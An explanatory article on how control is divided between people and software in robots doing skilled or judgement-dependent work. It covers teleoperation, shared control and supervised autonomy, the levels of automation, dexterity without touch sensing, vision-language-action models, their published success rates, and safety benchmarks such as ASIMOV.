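# Human Control and Autonomy in Robots That Do Work Requiring Judgement

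## Forms of control between remote operation and full autonomy

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. People control robots to different degrees. A surgeon at a console guides every movement of the instruments inside a patient, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner cleans while its owner is out. Between these two, people and software divide the work in various ways. A driverless taxi, for example, carries passengers across a city but occasionally sends a question to someone in an office. The division matters most where the work requires manual skill or judgement, such as operating on a patient, tidying a stranger's kitchen, deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus, handling radioactive waste, or choosing whether to fire a weapon.

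Engineers usually describe this range as one of rising "autonomy". ISO 8373, the international standard for robotics vocabulary, requires "a degree of autonomy" in its definition of a robot, as Wang, Xu and colleagues note in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026). But the word covers several things. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers from four leading journals and conferences. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label for a robot. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those the word meant that the robot runs without a human operator.

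Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy made people trust a robot more and another in which it made them trust it less. They suggest that both can be right, because the first seems to have measured autonomy as how little a person had to intervene, and the second as how much the robot appeared able to think. They also reject treating control as a fixed quantity, so that 90% for the human leaves 10% for the robot. A drone swarm keeps its operator as busy as a remotely driven robot does, even though the swarm does a great deal by itself and the remotely driven robot does nothing by itself.

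For work that needs judgement, it helps to ask who decides what to do and who produces the movement. The answers can differ. A person can decide that a cup should stay where it is without touching a control, or steer a robot arm by hand towards a target that software picked.

### Five ways to clear a table

A robot with two arms and a few cameras might have to clear a kitchen table after supper. On the table are plates, a wet glass and a bottle of pills with its cap half on. The plates and the glass go to the sink. It is harder to decide what to do with the bottle, because its owner may have left it out as a reminder of the evening dose or forgotten it within reach of a visiting grandchild.

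*Remote operation*, or teleoperation, means that a person at a distance controls the robot's movements directly and continuously. The operator sees the table through the robot's cameras, on a screen or in a headset, and holds a pair of controllers that the arms follow. She notices the bottle, decides to leave it, and lifts the plates out from around it. Software may improve her view, but she still makes the decisions and controls the movements. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on driving robots over rough ground, classes control as direct when the display marks hazards but leaves the operator with full authority. When the system enforces the hazard map, the paper calls it safeguarded teleoperation, which is a step towards shared control. At the table, a safeguarded arm would refuse to enter the space around the bottle even if the operator tried to move it there.

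In *shared control*, person and software both contribute to the robot's movement at the same time. The operator pushes her controller towards the glass. The software infers from the direction that she wants the glass, straightens the approach and caps the force of the grip so that nothing cracks. She still decides what goes where, though a wrong guess about her target can pull the hand towards the bottle that she meant to leave alone. A common way of mixing the two is a weighted sum. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) gives the weight as a number α, where 0 is full human control and 1 is full robot control. In the simplest version,

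velocity of the arm = (1 − α) × the person's command + α × the software's command.

With α at 0.25, a person pushing at 8 cm a second and software commanding 4 cm a second along the same line move the arm at 7 cm a second. In traded control, the person and the software take turns and never move the arm at the same time. For example, an operator drives the arm around the bottle and then leaves the plates to the software.

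In *remote assistance*, the person answers questions or gives advice while the robot's software controls all of its movement. The robot clears the plates unaided, stops at the bottle and sends her a picture with three choices: leave it, put it in the cupboard, or ask the household. She picks the first, and the software plans a path for the arm around the bottle.

The form is best known from driverless cars, and its boundary with remote operation has caused a good deal of confusion there. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, propose a test: find the point at which the person's input enters the machine's own processing. Input that goes into sensing or planning is assistance. Input that goes straight to the controllers or motors is driving. The equipment on the desk settles nothing. In their example the remote person has a steering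 wheel and turns it, and the car uses this only as a clue to whether the thing ahead is a real obstacle or a shadow, so she is still assisting. (They use "remote operation" for the whole family. The narrower use, for direct control alone, is better at keeping two quite different jobs apart.)

Advice can still cause harm. Shi and colleagues point out that when an assistant declares an area passable, the software may ignore an object it had detected. This makes it less able to avoid a collision, so someone has to keep watching. At the table, if a person mistakes the bottle for a pattern on the tablecloth and clicks "ignore", the arm will hit the bottle.

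Under *supervised autonomy* the robot acts by itself while a person monitors it or stands ready to help. The software identifies the bottle as medicine, applies a rule that medicine belongs in the cupboard, and starts the arm towards it. The supervisor can see this, perhaps on one of several screens, and can press a stop button. To keep the bottle out as a reminder, she must know that it should stay there and notice the arm moving in time to stop it. Automation was creating more such jobs when the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described them as having a great deal of responsibility and hardly anything to do.

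Under *full autonomy*, nobody supervises the robot while it works. If a robot clearing a table removes a medicine bottle, the owner finds out only when she comes home. People have still made decisions, but they made them before the work began. The manufacturer may have written a rule about medicine or chosen the examples that trained the software, or the owner may have said "clear everything" as she left.

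What happens when the person does nothing is often the quickest way to tell these forms apart.

| Form | Who decides what to do | Who produces the movement | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | The person | The person, through the robot | The arms stop |
| Shared control | Mostly the person; software guesses her aim | Both at once | The arms slow or stop, depending on the design |
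| Remote assistance | Software, except on points that it refers to the person | Software | The robot waits at that point |
| Supervised autonomy | Software, unless the person overrules it | Software | The robot carries on |
| Full autonomy | Software, within what people laid down beforehand | Software | The robot carries on; nobody is on duty |

A person is said to be *in the loop* when the robot cannot take a given step without her, and *on the loop* when it proceeds unless she intervenes. Both terms apply to single steps, not whole robots. The remote assistant, for example, is in the loop for the bottle but has no part in the steps involving the plates. Real systems mix these forms of control. *MOSAIC* (2026), a control framework for mixed teams of robots, lets one operator drive any robot directly, send it to a position, trigger a stored behaviour, or leave the robots to work through a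 set of points of interest. At some of those points, a robot pauses its mission and waits for the operator to tell it where to take a measurement.

### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale of automation came out of undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people might control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer's help, and set out ten levels. The version that most later writers use comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase:

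1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows a limited time for a veto and then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
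10. It decides and acts with no regard to the person.

For the pill bottle, the most important step is from level 5 to level 6, where the supervisor goes from being in the loop to being on the loop. If she has gone to make coffee, the bottle stays on the table at level 5, but the robot puts it in the cupboard at level 6. From level 7 upwards, she can only put the bottle back afterwards, if she finds out that it was moved. Engineers have since drawn up separate scales for cars and for surgical robots.

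A single number describes most robots badly. Levels 2 to 4 are about advice, 5 and 6 about permission, and 7 to 9 about reporting, and the lower levels don't specify how much help the person gets with the movement itself. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out. For the bottle, acquiring information means photographing the label, and analysing it means working out that this is a blood-pressure drug and that tonight's dose is still inside. Deciding means choosing between the table and the cupboard, and acting means closing a gripper on the smooth plastic.

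The robot that stops and asks for help automates much of the work of gathering information and acting, but almost none of the decision about the bottle. The reverse is just as easy to build. Software could read the label, check it against a dosing schedule and flash a warning to an operator who drives the arm by hand. The machine would then do nearly all the analysis and none of the movement.

This unevenness has several causes. Reading a label depends on vision, while gripping a half-closed bottle depends on controlling contact forces, so progress on one brings little progress on the other. Deciding where the bottle belongs requires facts about the household that cameras don't capture. Errors also differ in the harm they cause, and a misread label harms nobody until someone acts on it. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the degree of automation for each function first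 by its effect on the people who work with the system, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

The split also shows that it can be unclear who decides. Suppose the software labels the bottle "empty container" and proposes putting it in the bin, and the supervisor approves. She formally made the decision, but the software's analysis had largely determined it before she looked.

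### Judgement and embodied skill

The table is hard for a machine because it requires two separate things, embodied skill and judgement. *Embodied skill* is the competence that a body exercises in contact with the world, such as feeling that a screw is cross-threaded. Lifting a wet glass and picking up the bottle without popping its cap both take embodied skill. A *judgement-dependent task* is one whose right outcome nobody can fully specify in advance, so whoever does it must interpret the situation or weigh competing aims. Deciding where to put the bottle is such a task, because the owner's need for a reminder conflicts with the child's safety, and the balance between them changes when the child goes home.

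Getting the glass to the sink takes skill but little judgement, since everyone agrees that it should arrive in one piece, whereas the remote assistant's choice about the bottle takes only judgement. The difficulty of handling an object is a poor guide to how serious a mistake with it would be. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives organising medicine bottles as an example of a household task that is simple but high-risk.

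Skill and judgement overlap when handling an object reveals something that bears on the decision. Someone who picks up the bottle may find that it weighs almost nothing, or that the cap turns without catching. An empty bottle may be rubbish, or the owner may be keeping it to show the pharmacist. A loose cap is a further reason to put the bottle in the cupboard. An operator whose controllers relay forces from the gripper gets some of this information, but an assistant with only a photograph gets none of it. The questions of who decides and who controls the movement are therefore not quite independent. A person who no longer controls the movement may lose some of the information she would have used to decide, even if the decision is still hers.

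How much control people feel they have over a robot also depends on who operates it. Yang and colleagues showed 21 people a video of a home robot and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how much they would feel in control of four versions of it: one that ran autonomously on the manufacturer's program, one they had taught themselves, one that a hired professional drove remotely, and one they drove themselves. Participants rated the robot they drove highest, followed by the one they had taught. Ratings for the professional's robot and the autonomous one did not differ significantly. In the statistical model, a third party's involvement lowered the rating by about 2 points, and having the robot act by itself lowered it by about 0.9. The sample was small, young and drawn from around one American university, and the participants were imagining these robots rather than living with them.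 The result is still plausible, because a robot driven by a stranger is under human control but not under its owner's control.

Anyone who deploys a robot to do work requiring judgement has to choose which decisions and movements a person should control, and whether that person should be in the room, at a console or in an office supervising several machines. They also have to establish who is responsible if the robot's work leads to harm.

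## Why touch and dexterity are hard to automate

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or in intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and movement was difficult or impossible, which is now called Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) illustrates it with chess and Go, where programs beat the world champion but a person still had to move the pieces. The usual explanation is that hands and eyes evolved over millions of years, whereas algebra is recent. People therefore find handling things effortless and algebra hard, which makes how hard a job feels a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

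In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi made the related point that people know more than they can tell. People who lift a wet glass without dropping it can't say how hard they squeezed or how they knew it was starting to slip, so a programmer can't get the rule by asking them. Physical Intelligence, which develops software for robots, compares this to teaching the violin, where an expert's instructions are only a starting point and the student has to practise. A robot starts with less skill than the student, because even "pick up the knife" presupposes a skill that it lacks.

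Machine learning offers a way around Polanyi's problem, since a network can learn a skill from examples even if nobody has put the skill into words. But the examples have to contain the information the skill depends on, and examples of skills that rely on touch often don't.

### What a gripper cannot feel

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how much sensing ordinary handling involves. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure, some to skin stretching, and some to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. The muscles also provide information about their own length and tension.

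Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fails to pick up several matches, fumbles with the one she gets, and takes about four times as long. The videos show only one person, so the fourfold difference is just an illustration. But her eyes, muscles and knowledge of matches were the same both times, so the comparison shows unusually clearly what fingertip sensation contributes.

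The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper of the mid-1960s, which has two flat fingers that move together and apart. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who lists the limits of robots that learn from demonstrations: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of the fingers beyond opening and closing, no sense of touch, and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 cm, which Holson estimated from watching videos. Such a robot has to judge its grip on a glass by sight, but the gripper often blocks the camera's view of where it touches the glass.

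### Contact, cloth and hidden things

Engineers can train some robots in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Handling objects is harder to simulate because contact forces change abruptly. A finger a tenth of a millimetre from a glass exerts no force on it, but if the finger moves a little further, it may crack the glass. The grip also depends on friction, which a film of water alters. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, a grip that would drop a real glass can succeed in simulation, and the robot will learn it. Inserting a key is even harder to simulate because the key touches the lock at several points at once. Speed adds to the difficulty. When the robotics company Generalist announced its model GEN-1 in April 2026, it noted that friction behaves differently in fast movements and that a robot can no longer treat the scene as nearly still.

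Soft objects raise a different problem because their shape changes. Holson compares a wooden block, which rests on one of six sides, with a towel, which can crumple in countless ways. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of a rigid plate, but describing a shirt requires the position of every fold. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a paper on training robot models, tested two models on real robot arms, one with special pre-training and one without it. It reported the largest gap between them for deformable objects, based on ten runs per task.

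A robot also can't see much of what it needs to know about, such as the inside of a sleeve or the back of a cupboard, and some of it moves. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), a baseline model controlling a real arm succeeded in 61% of trials on tasks with stationary objects, such as putting a toy cob of corn on a rack, and in 29% of trials on tasks where the scene was changing. Each task had 40 trials. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, so movement may not explain the whole difference.

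### Too little to learn from

Language models learned from text that people had already written for each other. But Physical Intelligence points out that nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it without being able to explain it. The company therefore attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data. It believes that, with enough recordings, robots can learn skills that programmers can't write down.

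Generalist says it has over half a million hours of recorded physical activity, which it describes as the largest such collection in the world. By comparison, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 million hours to read a trillion words, and large language models train on several trillion. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because an hour of handling objects isn't equivalent to an hour of reading.

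The sources of data also differ in what they capture. Remote operation records the exact commands the robot received, but it is slow and expensive, and the operator usually feels little or nothing of the object. Film of people doing chores is cheap but doesn't record forces. As a compromise, Generalist pays for data from people who wear low-cost recording devices while they work with their own hands.

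### How a vision-language-action model works

Most of the recent progress comes from *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction in words and output robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Physical Intelligence in enough detail to follow how it works.

Training starts from an existing network that connects pictures with words, in this case a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The developers attach a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", which produces movements. They then gather recordings, each with camera images, the robot's joint positions and the commands that moved it. Many of these come from remote operators. Others come from earlier models' attempts, including failed ones, and from times when a person stepped in to correct the robot. The developers also add film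 of people at work and ordinary material from the web.

The training adjusts the network so that the recorded movements become more probable. In simplified notation, it maximises the average over all recordings of

log π(a | o, C),

where π is the probability that the network assigns, a is the next stretch of commands, o is the recent images and joint positions, and C is the instruction with any further labels. At bottom this is imitation, and plain imitation has a well-known weakness. If half the operators reach round a cup on the left and half on the right, their average goes straight into the cup. The action expert avoids this by flow matching, a method in which it starts from random numbers and learns to shift them in small steps until they form one plausible movement. It ends up on the left or the right.

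A robot trained on recordings of bad work would normally learn bad habits, so people score each recording from 1 to 5 for quality and mark the mistakes. The network receives these labels along with the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry by adding progressively worse demonstrations. The model with labels kept improving, while the model without them could get worse. When the robot is in actual use, the developers always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

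A run then goes like this:

1. A person or a second model breaks the job ("clean the kitchen") into steps such as "open the fridge door".
2. Optionally, an image generator draws what the cameras should see shortly, and redraws it every four seconds or when the step changes.
3. The main model receives up to four camera views with a few seconds of history, the joint positions, the current step and the drawn images.
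4. In five rounds of refinement, the action expert turns random numbers into 50 commands. On most of the company's robots that is one second of movement.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model looks again and plans afresh.

The calculation takes 38 to 127 milliseconds, and the arm follows its previous plan in the meantime. The model receives no touch or force data, so if the wet glass starts to slide, the model can react only once the slide shows in the images or the joint positions.

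### Brooks's argument and the developers' reply

Brooks criticizes companies building humanoid robots, especially Figure and Tesla, which announced in 2025 that they would train their robots mainly on video of people. These companies are confident because speech recognition, image labelling and language models all improved dramatically when researchers stopped hand-coding knowledge and trained networks on large amounts of data.

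Brooks disputes the history, arguing that speech recognisers don't learn from a microphone's raw signal. Engineers first cut the sound into short frames and separate its frequencies, using techniques from telephone companies that had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image networks have a structure modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, itself a technology for carrying speech across time and distance. In each case, people already knew how to capture the signal and replay it to another person. No comparable technology exists for touch, so video of hands leaves out the most important part of the signal, and collecting more video doesn't supply it.

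He also doubts that the networks learn the right things. They map current sensor readings to immediate arm movements, whereas people seem to follow a plan that they adjust by touch. He forecast that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts this with the view of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had called it "a few-years-away problem" that March. Both men have a commercial interest in the matter. Nvidia sells hardware to robot developers, and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which investors have told him humanoids will soon replace.

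The most direct test came from a list of household challenges that Holson chose to be beyond robots without touch. Peeling an orange, for example, takes fingertip actions that are both forceful and precise. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence, whose robots have no force sensing, had attempted most of the list with its π0.6 model. It collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks. The robots turned a key in a lock, made a peanut butter sandwich, washed a greasy pan and went through a self-closing door. On average, they succeeded 52% of the time and completed 72% of the work. A network with no previous robot training, put through the same procedure, never succeeded and completed 9% of the work. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated what’s possible with vision-only robots and simple manipulators."

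That result is strong evidence against the view that contact-rich work is impossible without touch sensors. Vision evidently substitutes for touch in many tasks, probably because cloth, butter and keys move visibly when pushed. The result is weaker evidence against Brooks's actual thesis, because he was writing about film of people, while Physical Intelligence trained on data from remotely controlled robots, which included the robot's own commands. A robot that fails half the time also isn't profitable. Holson has since published a harder list that includes opening a granola bar and finding page 67 in a paperback while holding it. In General Robots' *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he describes robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer."

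Figure's results are more relevant to the bet on video. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that robots' success at chores rose sixfold a month into a programme in which the company pays people to film themselves doing housework. This is the company's claim about its own robots. A sixfold rise could also be from 5% to 30% or from 15% to 90%, and only a rise to 90% would challenge Brooks's argument.

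### Results of 2025 and 2026

Developers report much higher figures for their own models than outside groups do. Most of the outside figures come from papers that propose a new model and test a company's model for comparison. *LM-X* (2026) did this on four kinds of real robot, and *Beyond Actions* (2026) did it on DexJoCo, a benchmark of dexterous tasks. These groups are independent of the companies, but their own models look better when the company's model scores poorly. The developers' figures include those in Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026), about a model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration.

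| Model | Tested by | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.6 | Physical Intelligence (developer) | Holson's household challenges | 52% |
| π0.7 | Ai and colleagues (developer) | A wide range of household tasks | Often above 90% if familiar, 60–80% if not |
| GEN-1 | Generalist (developer) | Servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes, packing phones | 99% |
| GEN-1.5 | Generalist (developer) | Ten short tasks | 59% after one demonstration, 83% after five minutes of data per task |
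| GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia) | *LM-X* (rival) | Seven tasks, 20 trials each | 51% |
| π0.5 | *LM-X* (rival) | The same seven | 36% |
| π0.5 | *Beyond Actions* (rival) | Eleven tasks, five of them two-handed | 39% overall, 10% two-handed |

Part of the gap arises because π0.5 is two versions older than π0.7. Part of it comes from the choice of tasks. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried didn't reach 99%, and the three in the table are repetitive jobs for which the robot had about an hour of practice data each. DexJoCo includes tasks that no model yet does well. The model that *Beyond Actions* proposes beat π0.5 comfortably overall, but unlocked a tablet computer in only 7% of attempts. In *LM-X*, all the models trained on the same demonstrations, and the paper's own model reached 73.5%. With 140 trials per model, chance alone could shift a score by about eight points either way, so the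 ranking is probably real for those tasks. It is unknown whether testers with no model to promote would get the same ranking.

Generalist shows GEN-1 folding 200 boxes in a row without intervention. If the robot really succeeds 99% of the time and each box is independent of the last, the chance of 200 straight successes is about 13%. The true rate may be higher, the company may have selected a good run, or "without intervention" may include some badly folded boxes that nobody stopped to fix. The robot would still be impressive in any of these cases. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models, and Generalist says it can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from. The company doesn't say how long a person takes to fold the same box by hand.

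How a robot copes with a room it has never seen matters more for home use. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, using sequences of three to six instructions such as tidying items or wiping up a spill, and report that it followed most of them. It is harder to establish whether the *tasks* were new. In one showcased task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, the model failed on its own but succeeded when a person talked it through each step. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* pointed out that the training data contained film of a different robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. Ai and colleagues concede that the dataset is so large that they can't be certain which tasks the model had effectively seen. This may not matter to a householder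 whose appliances resemble something in the training data.

### The same robot with a person at the controls

When a robot fails at a task, the cause may be its hardware, sensors or software. A person can help separate these by operating the same robot remotely, with the same cameras. If the operator can do the task, the hardware and images are good enough, and the software needs work. Otherwise, better software alone may not help, because the gripper or the sensing limits both the operator and the software.

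Sometimes a robot's hardware rules out a task before any trial. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, so neither a person nor a program could have turned the sleeve with it. The robot also couldn't peel an orange with its gripper alone, but it managed when the team gave it a tool.

Ai and colleagues ran the full comparison for folding shirts. They used a heavy two-armed industrial robot for which π0.7 had no laundry data, and recruited ten remote operators from the most experienced 2% of the company's staff, with an average of 375 hours at the controls. None had folded a shirt with that robot before, and they got no practice. Each made three attempts. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the work on average, against 80% and 85.6% for the model. (The success rate can't be quite right as printed. Thirty attempts allow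 80.0% or 83.3%, but nothing in between.)

The result shows that this robot can fold a shirt without touch sensors, and that the model controlled it about as well as a skilled newcomer did. The hardware may allow a success rate above 80%, since the operators would surely have improved with practice and thirty attempts leave a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The result also doesn't compare the model with a person folding a shirt by hand, who would hardly ever fail.

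An operator's failure is ambiguous too. Generalist attributes the slowness of remote operation to missing force feedback, delay and poor visibility, any of which can make an operator fail even when the robot is mechanically capable. Changing one sense at a time, as with the numbed fingertips, could help narrow down the cause. If an operator fails by sight alone but succeeds once her controllers relay the force of the grip, the lack of touch caused the failure. Holson argues that a robot that learns from such an operator can never do better than she did. GEN-1's speed is evidence against that as a general rule, since the model also learns from its own attempts.

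### Twenty steps in a row

Success rates for single actions overstate how well a robot will do a whole job. Clearing a table might take twenty steps, from grasping the first plate to setting down the last glass. If each step succeeds with probability p, and every step has to work, the whole job succeeds with probability p²⁰:

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
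| 99.9% | 98% |

A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps would therefore leave nearly one table in five unfinished or with something broken. To finish nine tables in ten, it would need to succeed at about 99.5% of steps.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Real failures often share a cause. Suppose that glare ruins every step on one table in a hundred and every step on the other tables succeeds. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the rate for whole tables is also 99%. An error can also make later steps more likely to fail, as when a plate put down crookedly makes the next one harder to stack. Engineers who test each step separately from a tidy start miss these knock-on errors, so multiplying their results will overestimate the success rate for the whole task.

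Recovery changes the figures more than anything else. Suppose that a robot notices a failed step with probability d and that a second try succeeds with probability r. The chance of getting through the step becomes

p + (1 − p) × d × r.

If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and recovers from 99% of the failures it notices, it will complete twenty steps 99.8% of the time when it notices every failure, but only about 90% of the time when it notices half. GEN-1 shows some ability to notice and recover from failures. When the robot bumped a washer out of its grip, it might set the washer down and grasp it again, wedge it against a slot, or use its other hand. Generalist warns that such improvisation can be a liability, because a user may not want the robot's solution.

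A robot needs to detect trouble early, because trying again doesn't help once a glass has shattered. The lack of touch makes this harder too, since fingertips feel a slip before a camera can see it. Companies keep people available to handle the remaining failures. A business whose robots pack orders using Physical Intelligence's models reports better success rates with each new version, and says this has reduced fatigue for its "remote intervention team".

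## What judgement involves and why people want to keep it

A robot could handle every object on the kitchen table perfectly and still be unable to decide what to do with the pill bottle. That decision requires applying a rule whose terms are open-ended, weighing conflicting aims, and noticing when the situation isn't one anyone planned for. People and machines can be good at one of these abilities and poor at another.

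### Rules, trade-offs and surprises

Following the rule "Keep medicine out of children's reach" takes judgement. Whether a shelf is out of reach depends on the child and on whether there is a chair nearby, and people disagree about whether a vitamin gummy is medicine. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) quotes roboticists who explained in 2009 why they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed part of that obstacle, because software now accepts rules written in English, but someone or something still has to decide whether a particular shelf is out of reach. A more exact rule, such as "above 1.5 metres", fails when the child climbs, and a rule about chairs needs another rule about what counts as a chair. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's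 report on an earlier robot model, calls the commonsense constraints on a robot among people "innumerable".

Weighing competing aims is hard even when everyone understands the rules. A surgeon removing a tumour that touches a nerve can cut wide, which makes the cancer less likely to return, or cut close, which saves more of the feeling in the patient's hand. No fixed rule determines how much risk is worth taking to keep more feeling. A pianist and a retired accountant might reasonably want different operations, so the surgeon needs to understand the patient's priorities as well as the anatomy.

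The psychologist Gary Klein gives an example of noticing in *Sources of Power* (1998). A fire commander's crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire, but the fire didn't respond as expected, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. Then the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. Noticing comes before the other two abilities because people don't look up a rule or weigh options for a danger they haven't noticed.

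The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that experts don't get their judgement from rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an expert changes gear without thinking and slows before a bend because the approach feels too fast. On this account, a program built from an expert's stated rules captures only what beginners need.

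This criticism does not apply to networks that learn from examples, as Dreyfus accepted in the 1992 edition of his earlier book on the limits of computers. But he doubted that they would generalise as people do, because what a person finds relevant depends on having a body, needs and a shared way of life. A robot trained on a thousand suppers may still treat the bottle like any other item to be cleared from the table.

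Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, defines judgement differently in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do *reckoning*, which is calculation with representations, and he accepts that they often do it better than people. *Judgement* is deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. It requires understanding that representations are about a world, and caring whether they fit it. Software can label the bottle "empty container" by reckoning alone, but a person with judgement treats the label as a claim that could be wrong, and checks it because she would care if a child were poisoned.

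Smith's account is hard to test, because even if a machine checked its labels against the world and made no more mistakes than a careful person, he could still deny that it cared. Whether the machine cared would make no difference to the grandchild's safety, though it might affect whether the machine should have the authority to decide.

### When people's judgement deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition saved lives. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they largely agreed that intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Feeling confident is not evidence that either condition holds. They retell the story of a physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid.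 He was infecting them himself, because he felt their tongues to confirm his hunches and didn't wash his hands.

Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals can have real expertise in some parts of a job and none in others. A surgeon's feel for tissue, for example, meets both conditions after enough operations, because anatomy is fairly regular and a badly placed cut bleeds at once. Feedback on how widely to cut comes years later, if ever, and the surgeon never finds out how the same patient would have fared with a wider or narrower cut. Records of many patients are probably a better guide for that decision than one surgeon's instinct.

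A driver gets immediate feedback on steering and braking, and years of practice at guessing whether a pedestrian is about to step out. She learns much less about rare dangers. If she glances at her phone a hundred times without crashing, she learns, wrongly, that it is harmless.

Someone who answers questions from driverless cars sees each scene for only a few seconds and is worse placed than either. The requests come from scenes the software flagged as unusual, so they contain fewer regular patterns to learn than an ordinary drive. Once she answers, the car moves off and another request appears, so she may never learn whether she was right unless her answer leads to a crash. After thousands of requests, she could become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate. Her employer could fix part of this by showing her what happened next or by mixing in old cases with known outcomes.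 It would be harder to give her the information the fire commander got from feeling the heat of the room and being there in the minutes before the decision.

### Recognising danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models understand physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, for which a Gemini model turned reports from American emergency departments into short scenarios. In one, which is close to the problem at the table, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model under test picks the most likely injury from four options, rates its severity, and judges whether a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother, would reduce the danger. Five people per scenario supplied the correct answers.

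The benchmark contains 319 written scenarios and 287 computer-generated video clips, most of which show no realistic injury. It also has 164 images, each paired with a physical limit on the robot, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and the model has to point to objects within that limit. The three leading models of September 2025 named the likely injury from text 92.3% of the time on average. The top scores were lower for judging whether an action was safe (74%) and for rating the danger left afterwards (66%). Models were also worse at recognising injuries on video. On the images, they broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often by misjudging what their gripper could hold.

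Those results are a year old, and newer models seem much better. In July 2026, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to a vision-language-action model. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells customer-service software, reproduces DeepMind's figures. ER 2 scored 97.9% on following safety instructions, compared with 47.2% for its predecessor from that April and 95.9% for Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 5. It scored 93.0% on detecting people within a metre, up from its predecessor's 51.1%. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say the instruction test measures whether models keep to physical constraints. The 2025 images tested the same kind of ability, but the scores may not be directly comparable. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, still cited the 2025 violation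 rates in September 2026, though by then they probably no longer described the best models.

The newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing judgement. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether a planning model will refuse unsafe commands, predict whether a task is possible, and ask for human help when it is uncertain. The launch announcements give no scores for it and refer readers to a separate safety report.

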